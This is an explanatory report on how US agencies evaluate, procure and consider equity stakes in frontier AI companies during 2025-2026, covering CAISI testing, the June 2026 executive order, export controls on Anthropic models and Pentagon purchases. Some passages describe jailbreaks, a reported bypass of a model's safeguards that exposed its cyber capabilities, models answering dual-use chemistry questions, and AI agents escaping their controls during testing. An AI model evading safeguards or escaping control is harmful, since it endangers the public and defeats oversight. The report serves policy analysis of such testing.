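# How governments test, buy and invest in frontier AI, and how the three roles are coordinated

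## The three roles governments play towards AI companies

Governments test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and buy them, chiefly for military use. They also put public money into the companies that build the models, or discuss owning part of those companies. The US government was doing all three at once in 2026. On 1 May the Pentagon announced that eight companies would put their AI on its classified networks, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*. Four days later, the government's testing centre reported in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. By July officials were in early talks about a 5% government stake in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, according to a Financial Times report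 that Ziady (2026) relayed for CNN in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*.

The same few companies appear on each list. Five developers have testing agreements with the centre: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which signed in 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agreements go back to August 2024, as the trade publication MeriTalk reported. All but Anthropic are also on the Pentagon's list. (xAI is there under the name of SpaceX, which now includes it, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026).)

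A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In pre-deployment evaluation, a government body tests such a model before its developer releases it. Defence procurement is the purchase of goods and services for the armed forces, here mostly access to models and the computing to run them. Public investment covers grants, loans and equity stakes, which are shares in the ownership of a company, with or without votes. The term is slightly loose for OpenAI, which has offered to give the state shares rather than sell them. "Investor" is still adequate, because the state would have an owner's interests.

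The three roles emerged one after another, beginning with testing. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023. An American counterpart began work in 2024 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce. NIST lists a pre-deployment test that the two institutes ran jointly. Large defence contracts followed on 14 July 2025, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to several frontier AI companies (CDAO, 2025). Proposals for the government to own shares in the developers became public in 2026, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly first raised the idea the year before (The Decoder, *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*).

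### Evaluator, buyer and investor

An evaluator wants to know what a model could help a malicious user do and how well its safeguards prevent it. Much of the work measures "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what they already know. A recent example is DualChem, a 600-question chemistry test that the company Scale AI developed in partnership with the US centre. Its questions are deliberately ambiguous because the same procedure might yield a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. The best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly, and even when a model recognised a question as potentially dual-use, it still answered in most scenarios, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Evaluators can use the accuracy figure to help judge how much a novice could gain from a model, and its readiness to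 answer to help judge its safeguards.

The evaluator has very little formal power over the company, because developers sign the testing agreements by choice. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up a second voluntary channel for models with advanced cyber capabilities, and its text rules out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that two members of the House of Representatives introduced in November to make government review compulsory. Until such a law passes, a bad test result matters mainly because someone other than the evaluator may act on it. Other parts of the government have already acted on concerns about models. Ziady reported that the White House asked OpenAI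 to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of approved partners, and that Anthropic's most advanced models were under export controls for a time.

The evaluator can get an unreleased model only from its developer, and it needs more than the finished product. NIST explains that developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. A company that came to see testing as a threat to its sales could become less forthcoming. The time available for testing also depends on the developer's release date. Under the June order, the government may have a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to share it with other trusted partners.

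As a buyer, a government needs to know whether a model can do useful work for soldiers and staff on classified networks, on terms the defence department can accept. A defence ministry has power through its contracts, because it can choose among vendors, set conditions and turn a company away. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, reported for Deutsche Welle that the Pentagon left Anthropic out of the May agreements after a dispute over safety restrictions on military use. Yet the Pentagon relies on private firms for the models, and its choice is narrower than the list of eight companies suggests, because Nvidia is mainly a chip company and Amazon Web Services and Oracle mainly sell computing.

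Government buyers of AI are in a hurry. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told an audience at SpaceX that "Speed wins" when he described what he wanted from the department's AI office, according to an account on the website of Air University, the Air Force's school for officers. By November 2026, the office's chief was saying publicly that it had moved beyond experimental prototypes. An evaluator who asks for another month is asking for a delay that the buyer's superiors have told it to avoid.

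An investor asks what a company is worth and what would change its value, and a public investor usually also has a strategic aim. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, keeps a count of the US government's recent stakes in companies. As a guest of Patterson and Mallaby in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, he named two criteria behind most of the deals so far: the field matters strategically, and private capital is not reaching it. The second is hard to apply to OpenAI, which private investors value at $852 billion. Mallaby is less sure of this because he thinks OpenAI's finances are weaker than its fundraising suggests.

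An investor's power depends on the kind of shares it holds. Altman proposes a holding in a fund like the one Alaska uses to invest its oil wealth. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the largest AI companies to pay a one-time tax in stock, which would give the government votes and board seats. In either case the state would gain when the company did well and lose when it did badly, and The Decoder points out that a government shareholder would therefore have a direct incentive to use public money to rescue a company after a failure. Governments also have far more time to act as investors than as testers or buyers. More than a year into the talks with OpenAI, the parties had set no terms, and the nearest thing to a deadline was the company's planned stock market listing.

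### The US bodies

| Role | Body | Where it sits | Its part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Commerce, inside NIST | Tests models under voluntary agreements; industry's main contact in government |
| Evaluator | National Security Agency (NSA) | Pentagon | Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" |
| Buyer | Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) | Pentagon | Awards contracts to frontier AI companies |
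| Buyer | Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) | Pentagon | Brings commercial technology into military use |
| Investor | Department of Commerce | Cabinet department | Has made more equity deals than any other department |
| Investor | Department of the Treasury | Cabinet department | Its secretary has taken part in the talks on an OpenAI stake |
| Investor | Office of Strategic Capital | Pentagon | Finances companies in fields that matter to defence |

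Several of these names have changed. CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary title since September 2025. A year later Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and NIST now calls CAISI the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, with its programmes and open solicitations unchanged, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Most documents from 2025 and 2026 use the older names.

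The three roles are not divided by department. The Commerce Department, for example, both tests models and holds shares in companies. About 30 equity investments, together worth $26.7 billion, have been announced since January 2025. Patterson and Mallaby attribute 17 of them to Commerce and seven to the Pentagon. The best-known investment is a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel.

The Pentagon takes part in all three roles. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that the power to designate a covered frontier model went to the NSA's director, who answers to the Secretary of War, rather than to a civilian standards agency. The department's buyers and its investment office also both report to the official in charge of research and engineering. Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) records that an August 2025 memo moved the CDAO under that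 official, and the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem* places the DIU and the Office of Strategic Capital in the same group. The grouping is looser than it appears, since the DIU's director still works directly with the secretary and his deputy, according to MeriTalk.

The June order made the Treasury secretary one of the three officials responsible for the new testing framework, alongside the secretaries of War and Homeland Security, although finance ministries do not normally examine software. Commerce, which has a testing centre, is only consulted on the framework.

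### What passes between the roles

An evaluator can give a buyer its test results. If a test shows that a model is very good at breaking into computer systems, a military buyer may want that ability but also hesitate to install the model on its own secret networks. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, through which national security experts from several agencies give feedback on evaluations. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings. Buyers could usefully share information with evaluators too, because they see how a model behaves over months of real work, which a short test before release cannot show.

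The government's roles as buyer and investor affect each other because a large government contract raises the value of the company that wins it. If the government owns shares in that company, it has a reason to award the contract that is unrelated to the quality of the product. Intel's case suggests how this might happen. Mallaby cites New York Times reporting that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, called the heads of other technology companies and urged them to use Intel as a supplier. Mallaby suspects that Altman hopes for similar help, and that the stake is meant to signal to the stock market that government business will follow. This is conjecture about Altman's motive, but the government's incentive to favor a company it partly owns would exist whatever he intends.

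The link from investor to evaluator is the most delicate. A government that owns shares in a company gains from a successful release, but as an evaluator it may have to report something that delays one. An evaluator also learns things about unreleased products that outside investors would pay to know, especially in the months before a listing. Altman discussed the stake with two officials whose departments are involved in testing, according to the Financial Times account in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Floats Giving 5% Stake To Government Amid IPO Race*. Lutnick's department contains CAISI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's helps to run the new testing framework. Trump signed the testing order on 2 June, and four days later Engadget reported on the OpenAI talks in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (Chen, 2026). None of this is evidence that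 anyone has distorted a test result. The talks had produced no deal when these reports appeared, so for OpenAI the link was still only a possibility.

### Coordination problems and oversight problems

Two things can go wrong when several agencies deal with the same companies. In a coordination problem, the agencies fail to share what they know or cannot agree on what to do. The Pentagon might install a model without hearing that CAISI had found a way around its safeguards, or two departments might make conflicting demands of one developer. The government's shareholdings already have a problem of this sort. Patterson complains that no person or department is accountable for the strategy behind them or for making sure that the departments talk to each other. Agencies can coordinate when they try. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that CAISI, an NSA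 security centre and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks, together produced ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents escape their controls during training or testing.

In an oversight problem, the agencies agree too easily, and no outsider, such as a congressional committee, an auditor or a court, can see enough to object. Information may still flow well inside the government.

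There are several signs of this second kind of trouble. A White House official announced on 3 August 2026 that the voluntary cyber tests were final, but gave no details of the metrics or of how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Reuters). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A classified process sets the threshold for a covered frontier model, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that officials may therefore have some room to widen or narrow their review without telling the public. IAPS, a policy institute, noted that the order leaves open which factors will decide the matter. On the buying side, the Office of Senator Warren accused the Pentagon of releasing no meaningful information about contractual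 limits on how the models are used. After the CDAO changed its name, experts asked for the kind of public information that the office used to supply (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

The testing centre may have stopped publishing research. According to HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, the centre has no permanent director, has released none of its regular assessments since August, and reports informally to a White House office. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, so this is weaker evidence than an official statement or an original report. The incident practices came out during the same months, which suggests that any halt applies to model assessments rather than everything the centre publishes.

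The distinction matters because fixing one problem can make the other worse. If one official directs the testers, the buyers and the investors, results will reach the people who need them, but a tester who disagrees with a purchase has no one else to appeal to. Strict separation protects the tester's independence but means that results take longer to reach a buyer who may be about to sign. Secrecy can also make the two failures look the same from the outside. When a model goes onto a classified network without any public dispute, the testers may have had no objections, the buyer may never have asked them, or they may have objected and been overruled.

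## How government evaluators test models before release

CAISI gets unreleased models only through voluntary agreements with their developers. It has renegotiated the first two, made with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. NIST attributes the changes to directives from the Commerce secretary and to the AI Action Plan, a White House policy programme of July 2025. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* attributes them to Trump administration priorities. The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026.

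The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release and to do research with the developers. NIST expects the agreements to help CAISI and the developers share information and to prompt developers to improve their products voluntarily. It also wants the government to learn how American AI compares with foreign AI, which is not a safety purpose. NIST's announcement describes these aims but omits the terms, such as how much notice a developer must give CAISI or how long testers may keep a model.

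### From access to feedback

An evaluation begins when the developer gives CAISI access to the model, often in a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and filters that screen questions and answers. If a tester asks the ordinary version how to make a nerve agent and it refuses, the tester learns that the safeguard worked once, but not whether the model could have answered. A user who later finds a way around the safeguard, known as a jailbreak, will get whatever the model can provide. Testers therefore need the modified version to measure what the model can do and the ordinary version to measure how hard its safeguards are to bypass.

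DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with CAISI, shows how such a test works. According to FedScoop, experts curated the questions and PhD-level reviewers evaluated them. Scale keeps the questions private because models learn from widely circulated tests, so a high score on a public test may reflect memory. On average, the models answered about half the questions correctly. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but they found no such pattern. This finding helps evaluators by identifying a specific weakness in the safeguards. It is weaker evidence of real-world danger, because a novice who gets a correct answer may still be unable to make the compound in a laboratory.

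Cyber tests can be more realistic, because testers can run the model's attacks against real software. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of June 2026. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that in tests with the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) but did not produce a working one. OpenAI concluded that Sol had not reached the "critical" cyber level in its internal safety policy, though a government tester with a lower threshold could disagree based on the same result.

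As with DualChem, biological tests have to measure both a model's knowledge and how readily it gives that knowledge to a user. The public evidence on biological testing is mostly about why officials are worried. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that concern was growing in the government that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help someone develop biological weapons.

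CAISI gets feedback from the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce and can have evaluators from other agencies join a test. It needs this help because, as a measurement agency, it may be unable to tell whether an answer about a weapon is dangerous or only sounds dangerous. Testing in classified settings probably helps protect what the government knows, since a well-chosen question about a pathogen or a network attack can reveal it.

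After testing, the evaluators tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides what to do about it. CAISI cannot require a fix. NIST says CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations. That count probably includes tests done after release, because NIST gave it directly after mentioning assessments both before and after release.

### Publication, money and staff

Little of this work has been published. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, cited two published CAISI evaluations in a letter to the White House. Both concern DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download, so CAISI needs no agreement to test them. Budd (2026) argued that the reports had helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models and that published findings help other researchers build better tests.

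He wrote on 26 June in response to a Wall Street Journal report published on 9 June. Unnamed sources had told the newspaper that officials instructed CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order. According to Gizmodo, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director. CAISI was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

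The pause appears to have lasted. In November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. This is better evidence than the aggregator's version of the same news. The claim that staff now report informally to a White House office is less certain, because it comes from two former officials who would not be named. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

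Five of the world's richest AI developers rely on CAISI to find problems they have missed, but the office is very small. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Its headcount is less clear, though the Associated Press calls the division "tiny" and reports that people have left. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, ExecutiveGov). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since run the centre alongside his main job.

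### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump's executive order created a second testing channel that covers only cyber capability and leaves chemical and biological risks to CAISI's existing agreements. The order gave three officials 60 days to set up the channel: the Treasury secretary, the secretary of War acting through the NSA's director, and the secretary of Homeland Security acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and, through NIST's director, the Commerce secretary.

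Their first task was a classified benchmarking process, which tests a model's advanced cyber capabilities and sets the threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may know that its model is above the threshold without knowing exactly what the threshold is.

The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and others in the Pentagon. NIST is not on this shorter list. The order is loosely worded. Read literally, it has the director set the threshold, but Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) takes it to mean that the director decides which models meet the threshold.

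The order gives no reason for choosing the NSA. Expertise is one likely reason, since the agency defends government systems and breaks into foreign ones, and its staff already work with secrets. Politics inside the administration probably mattered too. In early May the White House's cyber office was planning to have the Pentagon safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A draft from later that month left the Commerce secretary out of the consultation chain, and the White House added him only in the signed version, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The Wall Street Journal described the result as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper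 that some officials believed the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

The agencies' second task was to create a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The May draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14.

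The 30 days come before trusted partners get early access, so the public may have to wait considerably longer, although press accounts often describe the 30 days as a period before public release. The developer and the government choose the partners together. Early access is meant to let defenders, such as banks and water utilities, use the model to find flaws in their own systems before attackers have the same tool. It is also worth money to the firms that the government helps choose.

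The order's clause against mandatory licensing may reflect a legal limit as much as a policy choice. Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck, a software security company, argued in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that the president could not have gone further without Congress, because existing national security laws offer no obvious basis for requiring companies to submit models. Bills in Congress would supply that basis. The clause limits only the order's section on frontier models, and another part of the order preserves each department's existing legal powers. Wilson Sonsini pointed out that the clause does not affect export controls, and that a covered frontier model would be a strong candidate for them.

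This makes it harder for a developer to decide whether to ask for a determination. Asking may produce an official finding that supports later restrictions. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a client note from the law firm Skadden, that companies outside the framework may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

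### Whether the government met its deadline

The 60-day deadline for the framework, counted from 2 June, fell on Saturday 1 August. The White House declared the framework final the following Monday, and an official said it had been complete by the deadline but would not say when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Other reporting casts some doubt on the claim. White House staff met companies on 4 August to go over what Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, called the current draft, and she found it unclear whether the text was final. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on an earlier draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they had seen no details of the finished framework before the meeting.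 The administration probably had a document by 1 August, but it may not have had a working procedure. Outsiders are even less able to check on the classified benchmark, which was due the same day.

The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, which the White House chose to keep private. The official told Axios that unclassified material need not be broadcast to everyone. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Smaller developers complain that companies the White House did not brief have to decide whether to join a scheme they have not read. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reported critics' concern that the government was quietly deciding who gets a head start.

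### The export controls on Anthropic's models

On Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that the government could restrict access to models without it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The rule applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreign users at short notice, and it shut off both models for everyone that night (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

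The legal instrument was an "is-informed" letter, a notice that tells one company it needs an export licence. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in this letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An existing regulation lets Commerce require a licence when goods might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

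Mayer Brown's lawyers doubted that these powers extended that far. Commerce had never treated a model itself as a controlled item, as distinct from its weights, the numbers that training produces. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a customer use software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under the law, which would probably be unnecessary if the law already covered it. The lawyers accepted that the models' reported offensive abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but they found no precedent for a licence rule covering every foreigner worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

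The reported trigger was a finding about safeguards that did not come from a government test. According to press accounts that Mayer Brown summarises, an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards and could use the models' full cyber capabilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. An independent evaluator could have settled that disagreement by trying the same method on several developers' models. The government has not said whether CAISI or the NSA did this.

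Because Commerce published neither the letter nor its reasons, people were suspicious. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out, since the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. Nothing in the public record proves this, and the government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against it.

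On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5, but not from those on Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his website.

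### The delay of GPT-5.6

In OpenAI's case, the government acted before release and, as far as is known, without a legal order. Two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one for science policy, asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributed this to a source familiar with the matter and called it the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. Lutnick spoke to Sam Altman on 24 June and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*, citing the technology news site The Information, gives a harsher version of the call, in which Lutnick warned Altman not to release the model without approval.

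On 26 June OpenAI opened a limited preview. It sent the government the names of proposed customers, and the government gave feedback. OpenAI called this a short-term step taken at the government's request and said it did not want it to become the "long-term default". Lutnick's exemption for Mythos 5 is dated the same day. By that evening, two rival companies were offering their strongest models only to partners acceptable to the government, OpenAI by consent and its rival under an export rule.

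Axios' source explained the request by saying that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Officials had been able to preview what the model could do, so the delay was based on some kind of assessment, but it is not clear that this included a formal test. The framework did not exist yet, and there was no public threshold for the model to cross. The model had not reached the critical level by OpenAI's own measure.

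Testing played a clearer part in ending the delay. The White House cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, according to the German broadcaster DW, citing Axios. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" and called the government's technical abilities impressive, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). His account is the best available sign that government testing improved a product, though he needed the government's goodwill. He named Lutnick and Bessent among the officials he had dealt with, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). He had also discussed a government stake in OpenAI with both men.

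OpenAI could have refused the request, but Commerce had just taken Anthropic's models off the market, and OpenAI had reason to think the same could happen to GPT-5.6. Fear of this was probably not its only reason for complying, because Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models were removed. Still, OpenAI said it launched only after a "green light" from the government, which is very close to the preclearance the June order disclaims.

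Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab described the government's approach as a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. Their criticism seems right about releases, because officials controlled when two companies could sell their models, without published criteria or a way to appeal. It seems wrong if extended to testing, because no official is known to have forced a company to submit a model for evaluation. Later in July, Google announced that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, so the practice was becoming routine before the framework was finished.

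### A civilian agency or an intelligence agency

Supporters of a civilian evaluator can point to car safety testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and sets standards, as the Associated Press noted in its report on CAISI. Anyone can check the work, and manufacturers know which standards they have to meet. NIST could do something similar for AI because it is a measurement agency that does not use the models in military operations. Its findings can help people outside government, such as a company deciding whether DeepSeek is safe to install. NIST also covers chemistry and biology, where the NSA has no obvious advantage.

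The case for having the NSA test models is strongest for cyber capabilities. To judge whether a model gives attackers something new, a tester has to know what the best attackers can already do, and much of that knowledge is secret. The NSA also has far more money and staff than CAISI, which has $10 million a year. Budd, who wanted CAISI to resume publishing, called the NSA's cyber expertise "world-class" and asked the White House to let the two agencies work together.

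The NSA has a potential conflict of interest because it is part of the Pentagon, which also buys these models. A model that is unusually good at breaking into computers would be dangerous if criminals used it, but it would also be useful to an intelligence agency. The NSA's director could therefore have reasons to keep such a model from the public for longer than safety requires, or to avoid a dispute with a company whose model the department wants. There is no evidence that either has happened, but with the threshold and results kept secret, there would be little chance of finding out.

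CAISI sits in a civilian department, but that has not protected it from similar pressure. White House officials stopped its publications within days of the order. Its parent department also issues export controls and holds shares in technology companies, and Lutnick, who oversees the testers, signed the letter to Anthropic. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute critical of the administration, argued more broadly in *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests undermine trust in the government's ability to oversee AI risks.

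The evidence favours giving the NSA the secret part of cyber testing and CAISI the rest, with CAISI free to publish what it safely can. The two agencies have shown they can work this way. Their joint incident practices with CISA drew partly on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov. The June order gives CAISI a much weaker position. NIST's director advises on how to build the benchmark, but the NSA's director need not consult him about the determination, and the order gives CAISI no procedure for recording a disagreement.

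## How the Pentagon buys and checks frontier models

The Pentagon can buy a model without CAISI's approval. Its own officials choose the vendor, decide whether the software may run on military networks, and must find out whether it works. Outsiders know a good deal about how the department buys and secures these models but very little about how it tests their performance.

### From a need to a prototype

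An ordinary weapons programme begins with a written requirement, such as a range or a rate of fire, and testers later judge the weapon against it. OpenAI's June 2025 award, worth up to $200 million, had a much looser aim. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*, the company was to develop prototypes for both warfighting and office work, but the announcement named no missions. An official added only that OpenAI would build "agentic workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question. The CDAO had earlier listed possible uses ranging from cyber operations to human resources. Prototypes are a sensible way to explore such a wide range of uses, but testers have no standard to judge the model against until someone picks a task.

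The deal was a prototype other transaction agreement, which US law does not treat as a procurement contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary federal purchases, does not apply to it by default, so officials can negotiate most terms directly with the company. This can save months, and it suits software companies without the accounting systems that established defence contractors keep for government auditors.

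Other transaction agreements are exempt from the standard procurement rules and face fewer checks than ordinary contracts. For an ordinary contract, officials must hold full and open competition or justify an exception in writing, but for an other transaction agreement they need to hold a competition only as far as is practicable. Federal cost accounting standards do not apply, and neither does the law that makes vendors certify their cost data on large negotiated deals, although that law exempts commercial products and might not have covered off-the-shelf software anyway. A company that loses an ordinary contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, and the protest can freeze the award for up to 100 days. If the award is an other transaction agreement, GAO considers only whether the agency was entitled to use that type of agreement.

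If a company won its prototype work in a competition and completes it successfully, the department can order production from it without holding another competition. OpenAI told DefenseScoop that its project was structured to lead to a production agreement of this kind. The first award can therefore be worth much more to a company than its dollar ceiling.

The missing checks mainly protect taxpayers and rival vendors, and none would have shown whether a model gives reliable answers. But the contract form affects testing indirectly, because a prototype can stay outside the programmes that the Pentagon's independent testers must oversee.

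On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon named Google, xAI and Anthropic alongside OpenAI for awards of up to $200 million each, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). The four maximums total $800 million if OpenAI's is the award it received in June, as seems likely, but actual spending can be far lower. Doug Matty, who then ran the CDAO, said that commercial products would speed up the use of AI in warfighting, intelligence and office systems. The department did not have to build its own models, but developers had designed these products mostly for other customers.

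### Accreditation and GenAI.mil

Before software runs on a military network, a responsible official has to grant it an "authority to operate", a formal acceptance of the risk. For cloud services, the department also uses Impact Levels, which rise with the sensitivity of the data. Level 5 is the highest for unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Accreditors look mainly at the security of the system around the model, such as who can log in, where the data is stored, and whether an intruder could read it. Even on a very secure system, a model can still make errors such as misreading a map or inventing a regulation.

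GenAI.mil is the department's platform for everyday AI use. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials intended it for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. They said ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic kept Claude off the platform. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be available in early July 2026, as Konkel and Kelley reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026). It arrived on 31 August after months of security testing, according to Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Grok joined the same day.

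Both new products, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, have Level 5 accreditation. ChatGPT Mil handles chat, files and custom assistants, and the department recommends it for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Starshield AI supplies Grok for Government, which offers faster and slower reasoning modes. Its suggested uses include supply chain management and market research for purchasing staff, according to Executive Gov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*.

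In May the department said that 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil. About two months later Cameron Stanley, Matty's successor, put the number at 1.7 million (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026), and at the end of August the department's figure was still just above that. These totals include anyone who has ever used the platform, so they show its reach but are little evidence of its value.

*The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, an article on the technology website BGR, reports that early users had mixed opinions. Some liked the platform for memos, slides and award packages but doubted it could do much more. Others worried about invented facts and leaks of sensitive information. The department had promoted Gemini's use of stored Google search results as a protection against invented answers, but some service members feared these results could corrupt their work.

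### Classified networks

The agreements of 1 May 2026 extended the purchases to classified networks, for "lawful operational use". The eight companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a startup that Nvidia backs. Some reports list seven because Oracle joined later the same day (Breaking Defense, 2026). The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for data classified up to Secret, and Level 7, which appears to mean more highly classified networks.

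In its *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department stated that the companies would provide resources to deploy their products at Levels 6 and 7, but it gave no prices, dates or test results. Signing an agreement does not put a model on a network, and some of the products may have arrived much later. Edwards relays a report that the companies' products were already running on GenAI.mil at both levels, but this probably confuses two programmes. In the same article, Stanley says the department was still looking at higher classification levels for GenAI.mil.

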